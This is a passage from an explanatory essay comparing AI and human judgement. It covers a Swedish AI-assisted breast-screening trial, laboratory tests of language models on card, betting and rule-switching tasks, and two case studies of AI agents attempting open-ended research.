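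Breast screening depends more on judging scans than on listing possible diseases, because the main decision is whether to call the woman back. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI, which marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to a single radiologist. In results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, screening caught about 81 per cent of cancers with AI and 74 per cent without it, with the same rate of false alarms. With AI, radiologists also had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. This is the strongest evidence here about real patients, but the trial measured radiologists working with a machine, so it can't show whether the AI judged the scans better or drew attention to spots that a tired reader would have missed.

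### Cards, bets and changing rules

Some laboratory tests remove breadth from the comparison by showing every option. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three such tests to five language models from 2024 and early 2025 and to 360 people (120 per test), nearly all students.

In the test of uncertainty, players drew 80 times from four decks of cards. Two decks paid well on each draw but lost money over time because of large penalties, and the other two paid less but were better in the long run. All five models beat the students. In the last ten rounds, the students chose one of the better decks 62 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 71 per cent, and the other four models 96 or 97 per cent.

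In the test of risk, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. Players could see how many boxes there were of each colour, and had to guess the colour of the box with the coin and bet between 5 and 95 per cent of their points on the guess. The models almost always picked the more common colour, while the students often didn't, especially when the split was six to four. Three models scored higher than the students overall, GPT-4o tied with them and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

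Whether a bet is good depends on the goal. With 100 points and a split of six to four, betting 95 per cent on the more common colour leaves an average of 119 points, compared with 105 after a bet of 25 per cent. But the larger bet loses two times in five, leaving only 5 points. Li and colleagues treated the bet with the highest average as the best, and the two top-scoring models bet about 90 per cent of their points whatever the odds. The students bet more when the odds were better, which many people would call wiser.

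In the test of changing rules, players had to work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number. The rule changed without warning after eight correct matches in a row. Four models did better than the students, and DeepSeek-R1 tied with them. The four better models made more errors by sticking to an old rule than by answering at random, while the students did the opposite.

The players could see every option and didn't need fast reactions, so the models' lead suggests an advantage in accuracy, including the steadiness that helped Goldberg's formulas beat psychologists. But some of that advantage probably came from memory. Before every decision, the models received a written list of all their earlier choices and results, while the students saw each result and their running total and had to remember the rest. Giving the students the same list would show how much of the lead came from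 judgement.

### Research without an answer key

Open-ended research has no fixed list of options and no quick way to check them. *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents, language models that can run programs and work through long tasks, tried to answer questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

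Two projects are too few to show how often this would happen, and the authors may have favoured their own approach. But lack of speed doesn't seem to have been the problem, since the agents finished the work. They may not have thought of the right experiments, or they may have misjudged how much their results showed, and a verdict on the finished work can't tell us which. In the attempts on Erdős problems, the model could try again when Lean rejected a bad proof, whereas these agents had to judge the quality of their own work.
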